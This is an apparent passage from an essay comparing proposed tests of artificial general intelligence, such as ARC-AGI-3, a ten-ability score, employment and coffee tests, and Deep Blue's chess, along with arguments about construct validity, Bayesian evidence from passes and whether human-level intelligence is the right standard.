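That penalty can be too harsh. A deaf person who got full marks for everything except auditory processing would also score zero by the geometric mean, and 90% by the ordinary one, but nobody would conclude that they lacked general intelligence. How much a gap matters depends on what else a person or system can do to compensate for it, so the ten separate scores are more useful than any average.

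Hendrycks and colleagues address the problem of hidden gaps by reserving the name AGI for a score of 100%, which requires full marks in every area. The total can still mislead people about how close a system is to AGI, and the example of the deaf person suggests that a general intelligence doesn't need 100%.

### Seeing the grid and reading it as numbers

ARC's puzzles may reward visual habits that people already have. In the experiment with the redrawn platform game, people became far slower when objects no longer looked like objects. ARC's designers deliberately kept that kind of cue. People see a shape at once, whereas the models get each frame of an ARC-AGI-3 game as 4,096 cells of text.

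The foundation replies that anyone can be expected to have these few basic ideas, such as that objects persist and that shapes have insides. It also argues that models weren't held back by difficulty reading the frames, because Opus 4.6 did very well in one game with Duke's harness and the same input. But that harness let the model write programs to extract information from earlier frames, which may have made up for its inability to see them. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) disagrees with the foundation and argues that perception, rather than planning, determines results on ARC-AGI-3.

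Astra's near-perfect score shows that a model can now overcome this disadvantage, but earlier models may have scored low partly because they received the games as tables of numbers. Researchers could measure how much sight helps people by giving human players the same tables. Most would probably score far below 48%.

### Whether separate abilities add up to a job

A system that scores high in all ten areas might still not be a good employee. A manager has to notice that someone is late, remember the attendance policy and decide what to do, all at once. Luna, the AI shop manager, failed at this even though the policy was in its records. Separate tests of memory and reasoning could miss that failure.

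The theory is also based on differences between people, whose abilities tend to go together. Someone who is very good at mathematics can usually remember yesterday's events. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories, so a machine's good score in one area is a much less reliable sign of its ability in others. Ten areas that describe people well could also omit an ability that nobody thought to test because every healthy adult has it.

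Hendrycks and colleagues have a good reason for testing the abilities separately. In a larger task, a strength can hide a weakness. For example, a system that can't remember what was in a file can reread the whole file. That might work for a short project but fail after six months, and a direct memory test would reveal the problem early. They also say that their score doesn't directly predict automation, so finding out whether AI can do a job still requires testing it on that job.

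### Leaving out the body

Neither approach tests physical skill. ARC-AGI-3 avoids it by being turn-based, and Hendrycks and colleagues exclude movement and touch because they want to measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". A system could score 100% on their test and still be unable to make coffee or drive a car.

Excluding physical tasks is reasonable if the question is whether AI could do remote work, and it avoids marking a system down for a weak gripper. But it also excludes learned mental abilities, such as judging how hard to squeeze a cup.

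## What passing or failing one of these tests proves

Every test leaves something out, so what a result proves depends on what the test measures and what other ways a system could have passed it. In this table, "in part" means people have tried pieces of the test or easier versions of it.

| Test | Measures | Prior knowledge allowed | Pass mark | Has anyone run it? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
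| Turing test | Substitution, in a chat | Anything | Judges can't tell it from a person | Yes | Passed (short chats) |
| Driving after twenty hours | Learning | Disputed | Not set | No | Open |
| Coffee in a strange kitchen | Skill | Anything except that kitchen | Coffee served | In part | Open |
| University degree | Learning and skill | Not specified | Graduation | No | Open |
| PhD | Learning and skill | Anything | An original thesis, defended | In part | Partly met |
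| Einstein test | Skill | Knowledge up to 1911 | General relativity | No | Open |
| Remote Labor Index | Skill | Anything | A client would accept the work | Yes | 41.3% |
| GDPval | Skill | Anything | An expert prefers the work or calls it a tie | Yes | 74% |
| Employment test | Substitution | Anything | Acceptable work in paid jobs | In part | Open |
| Ng's surprise job | Learning and substitution | Anything, but the job is secret | As good as a skilled professional | No known trial | Open |
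| $100,000 into $1 million | Substitution | Anything | $1 million, legally | In part | Open |
| Metaculus's four tasks | Skill and learning | Few SAT exams, limited game practice | All four, by one system | In part | Open |
| Marcus–Brundage bet | Mostly skill | Anything | Eight of ten tasks | In part | Open |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learning | A few basic ideas, such as objects | Human efficiency | Yes | 62.7% or 99.9% |
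| Ten mental abilities | Separate skills | Anything | Full marks in all ten | Yes | 57% |

Most completed trials measure skill, which is the easiest thing to test. ARC-AGI-3 measures learning, but only in small games. Nobody has run a full trial of whether an AI can learn a real-world activity from little practice. The AI-run shops came closest to testing whether AI can replace a worker, but they had no pass mark and no human manager for comparison.

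### Whether a score supports the claim

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is meant to, into several questions. One is whether the test covers all the important parts of the ability. The coffee test covers one chore, so it is weak evidence about housework in general. Another is whether the score predicts performance elsewhere. GPT-5.2's results show that a GDPval score is a poor guide to success on freelance projects. A third is whether something other than the ability affects the score, as GPT-4.5's slang did in the Turing test.

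A team of 29 reviewers examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that researchers mostly report a score as if it were the ability itself. For example, a model that does well on a set of mathematics problems gets credit for mathematical reasoning.

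### How chess fell to a specialised program

Before computers played chess well, every good player was a person, and people need memory, planning and judgement to play. It was natural to conclude that a machine would need them too. MIRI quotes the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1976 that a program of grandmaster strength would bring us "within an ace" of ultra-intelligent machines. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might get bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry.

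The chess programs that won relied on search. Such a program lists its legal moves, the opponent's possible replies, its own next moves and so on, then scores the positions at the end of these sequences. It assumes that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program, and picks the move that guarantees the best score. It can't search a whole game. *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011) gives averages of 38 legal moves per turn and 84 turns per game, which makes more than $10^{132}$ possible games. But a fast computer with a good way of scoring positions could win without searching that far.

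Deep Blue had very little knowledge even of chess. Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, pointed out that it couldn't explain checkmate or work out that a bishop on a black square can never reach a white one because bishops move diagonally. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's developers, says in AI Business' *25 Years Ago Today* that even a small change to the rules would have required building a new system.

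The mistake was to assume that a task can only be done the way people do it. A specialised system is most likely to find another way when the task has fixed rules, complete information and a clear result, and is easy to practise many times. Chess meets all four conditions, but managing a shop meets hardly any, so a shortcut is harder to find there, though one may still exist.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

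Passing a test is necessary for general intelligence if every general system would pass it, so a single failure rules general intelligence out. Passing is sufficient if only a general system could pass, so a single pass proves general intelligence. Hofstadter thought beating everyone at chess was sufficient, but Deep Blue showed that a program could do it without general intelligence.

Most of the tests in the table aren't necessary conditions for human-level intelligence either, because many people would fail them. Blind people can't drive, and most adults don't have a PhD. MIRI suggests that researchers could turn the employment test into vocational exams for every important job, but concedes that probably no one could pass them all.

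Failures can still be informative if the tester chooses ordinary tasks. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) argues that finding tasks that people can typically do and a system can't is enough to show that the system isn't AGI. Remembering a colleague's correction the next day is a much better choice of task than discovering general relativity, because most people can do it.

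To show that a system is AGI, they would use a large set of tasks that testers can keep adding to. If the system kept passing, any undiscovered failures would probably be too unusual to matter in practice. They expect the pass mark to be very high but below 100%, since people can't do everything either, and they don't suggest a number.

### How much a pass should change our minds

Most results fall between proving something and proving nothing. Suppose we think there is a 0.2 chance that a system is general, and a general system would pass a certain test 90% of the time. If a system built specially for the test would pass with probability $f$, then after a pass the chance that this one is general is:

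$$P(\text{general} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times f}$$

Developers can prepare for an announced test, so $f$ might be 0.6. If the task is a surprise, it might be only 0.1. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the difference matters:

| Test | Specially built system passes | Chance it is general after a pass | Chance it is general after a failure |
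|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 60% | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Unannounced | 10% | 0.69 | 0.03 |

Passing the announced test hardly changes the estimated probability that the system is general, whereas passing the surprise test more than triples it. Failing either test lowers it a great deal, but only because a general system would nearly always pass. In a coffee-making test, though, a robot's hands might be so clumsy that even a general system would succeed only 20% of the time. If a specialised system would succeed 10% of the time, a failure would lower the estimate only from 0.2 to about 0.18.

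Passing several different tests is stronger evidence than passing one. A system that passed two surprise tests would reach a probability of about 0.95, provided that a specialised system that had passed the first was no more likely to pass the second. If both tests rewarded the same training, the second pass would add less evidence.

People can also agree about the test and still disagree about what the result proves. A sceptic who started with a probability of 0.01 would reach only about 0.08 after one surprise pass.

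### Exams written for people

An examiner can judge a learner driver after one drive because the examiner can assume the learner has ordinary human abilities, such as recognising a child in a Halloween costume as a child. The OECD's *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence* argues that tests for people always take such abilities for granted, so a machine's pass doesn't support the same conclusion as a person's. For example, a program might explain what happens to the particles in a melting block of iron but not know whether anyone can fold a watermelon. Exams also don't reward "I don't know", which is often the right answer at work.

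The same problem affects what examiners choose to ask. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators. Its examiners choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score doesn't show that a model can handle harder numbers.

The OECD's examples date from the time of GPT-3, and several of its complaints about language and common sense are out of date. But its main argument still holds, because a machine can have one ability without the others that usually accompany it in people, as GPT-5's marks for mathematics and memory showed. Testers can deal with this by testing separately for the abilities that a pass would imply in a person, and by drawing narrower conclusions. For example, passing a bar exam shows that a model can answer legal questions, but not that it can look after a client.

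### Training for a published target

Developers can also train for any test they know about. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor complain in *AGI is not a milestone* (AI as Normal Technology, 2025) that benchmarks encourage companies to build systems that score well but aren't necessarily useful. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models and checked by people, says that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years.

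The usual defence against developers preparing for a test is to keep its tasks secret. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) also recommends that an independent body check both the tasks and the results. But secrecy protects only the particular questions. ARC Prize kept its puzzles private, and models still learned the format. Ng's test is better protected because the developer doesn't know which job to prepare for.

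Training a system for a specific target is sometimes fine. If a developer trains a system to make architectural drawings and it makes good ones, the client has what they wanted. But its success is then weaker evidence that it could do anything else.

### Moving the goalposts

People who are impressed by AI often complain that whenever a machine passes a test, critics decide that the test never required intelligence. Claude Shannon, who wrote the first article on programming a computer to play chess, anticipated this in 1950. According to Ensmenger, he wrote that success would force people either to admit that machines might think or "to further restrict our concept of 'thinking'".

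Critics reply that they have learned the old goal was a poor proxy. They were plainly right about chess. This reply is less likely to be an excuse if someone raised the objection before the machine passed, or if the critic can identify something important that the machine still can't do. A critic who says only that the machine isn't really intelligent meets neither condition. Newell's group met the first in 1958, when they compared a possible chess machine to the wheel, and Davis's question about the bishop meets the second.

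Still, the long series of abandoned goals should worry critics. In *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, Hofstadter says it gave him pause when "unreachable goals" began to fall, as programs beat Kasparov and later succeeded at Go. If a different program reaches each goal, each program may have used its own shortcut. That explanation is less convincing when one model reaches many goals, although training on a large share of everything people have written could be a shortcut to several at once.

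Companies can also change the standard, by making AGI easier to claim. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI companies have enormous incentives to announce AGI, since their valuations may partly depend on the promise of it. Both sides would find it harder to change their standards if they wrote down what passing a test would prove before anyone saw the results.

### Whether people are the right standard

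Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that the human standard is a mistake because people aren't general at all. Evolution made people good at the tasks that mattered for survival, and they don't notice what they can't do. For example, Magnus Carlsen is perhaps the greatest human chess player ever, but an ordinary computer program can easily beat him.

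Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act well in every possible environment. They think a brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people never have enough of these, so they can learn only a tiny fraction of what is possible.

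Goldfeder and colleagues are right about human limits, but their objection is mainly to the word "general". A human-level test checks whether a machine can do what people do, and the result matters even if people can do only a small part of what is possible. They reply that words matter when they define a field's goal, and that copying people is too modest an aim.

Their alternative is an AI that can learn to outperform people at anything important that people do, and can also do useful things that people can't. They would measure how quickly it adapts to new tasks, which would keep the main idea of LeCun's driving comparison. But they reject OpenAI's definition of AGI partly because testing it would require an ever-growing set of tasks, and so would testing for "anything important".

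Four academics at UC San Diego, led by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, start from the same human limits and reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In a 2026 *Nature* commentary, which Johnson describes for the University of California, they argue that no person knows everything or can do every task, so nobody should require it of a machine. By reasonable standards, they argue, today's language models are already AGI. They sort the evidence into three tiers: ordinary conversation, expert work such as winning olympiad medals, and revolutionary discoveries. They think models have reached the first two, and few people reach the third.

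This is a good answer to anyone who demands perfection or a Nobel Prize, but a weaker answer to the evidence from work. Chen and his colleagues object to requiring instant learning. Employers don't require that of people either, but they do expect an employee who agrees to stop giving discounts to remember the agreement a few days later, which Claudius failed to do.

### Whether any threshold matters

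Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it matters when a system becomes AGI. The first nuclear weapon was a milestone because everyone could see that it worked and it changed the world immediately. They expect neither to be true of AGI. Firms have to develop products, retrain staff and reorganise before a new technology has much effect, and with electricity and computers this took decades.

Many AI researchers also expect a long delay between machines outperforming people at every task and the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which the median forecast was 2047 for the first and 2116 for the second. Changing the wording of a question can move such forecasts by 10 to 15 years, far less than this 69-year gap.

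The delay could be much shorter if AI needs little practice in each workplace. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan says that systems will often have to learn about unusual cases inside real organisations, which limits how fast things can change. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, asks whether future systems might learn enough in areas where data is easy to collect and apply it elsewhere. If they can, a test of how well a system learns new work would provide important evidence about the speed of change, even if it didn't identify a single day when everything changed.

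A narrower threshold might also matter more than AGI. In *The term AGI is almost useless*, Toner suggests that people who expect a sudden change should name the milestone they think will cause it. One of her examples is fully automated AI research, which could speed up AI development. An AI could reach that milestone without being able to make coffee or run a shop.

### Principles that the tests break

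Morris and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind, proposed six principles for defining AGI:

1. Judge what a system can do, not how it does it.
2. Consider both how many things it can do and how well it does them.
3. Require mental abilities, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but not physical ones.
4. Ask what the system could do, not whether anyone has put it to use.
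5. Test it on realistic tasks that people value.
6. Describe levels of progress instead of a single finishing line.

"Levels of AGI" compares AI systems with people who already have the relevant skill. A "competent" AGI would do at least as well as the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks, and an "expert" one would reach the 90th percentile. The paper puts Deep Blue at the 99th percentile, but classes it as narrow AI because it only played chess.

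The driving test breaks the third principle because driving is partly physical. Morris and colleagues would class even a car that could drive itself anywhere as narrow AI. The test also seems to break the first principle, because LeCun is interested in how the car gained its skill. However, Morris and colleagues count learning new skills as an essential ability, and a car that learned to drive in twenty hours would be evidence of that ability, with driving as just the example.

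A PhD raises a harder problem for the first principle. Narayanan and Kapoor describe an AI agent that, when asked to play chess, downloads a chess program and runs it. If only results matter, the agent plays superb chess, but a doctoral student who obtained a thesis in a similar way would fail. A viva can still fit the principle if the examiners ask new questions about the work and judge the answers, without trying to decide whether the candidate understands as a person would. Goertzel's robot student test also breaks the fourth principle, because a university has to admit the robot. If every university refused, that wouldn't show the robot lacked ability.

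Nilsson changed the employment test to avoid this problem. MIRI explains that he first wanted programs to perform people's jobs, then decided that showing they could would be enough, partly because many current jobs will disappear. His list of jobs still conflicts with the third principle, since it includes roofer's helper.

The revised employment test also brings the fourth principle into conflict with the fifth. Narayanan and Kapoor call it a "category error" to test in a laboratory whether an AI outperforms people at their jobs. Whether an AI could do a medical researcher's job, for example, depends partly on whether society would let it run large experiments on patients. Making the test more realistic brings it closer to employing the system.

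A laboratory can't reproduce a whole job, but a limited trial can test much of one while a person keeps control of risky decisions. Andon Labs ran roughly this kind of trial with Luna. The law didn't stop Luna from applying its own attendance policy, so its failure to do so was good evidence about its ability.

Burnell and colleagues recommend using trials in real work alongside tests of ten separate mental faculties. They would compare each system with a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school, and publish a profile of its strengths and weaknesses. They would also test the whole system, including its built-in tools. They acknowledge that a better harness would then make the same model count as more intelligent, as if a person became cleverer by picking up a calculator. Good tests are still scarce for learning, attention, social understanding and metacognition, the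 ability to monitor one's own thinking.
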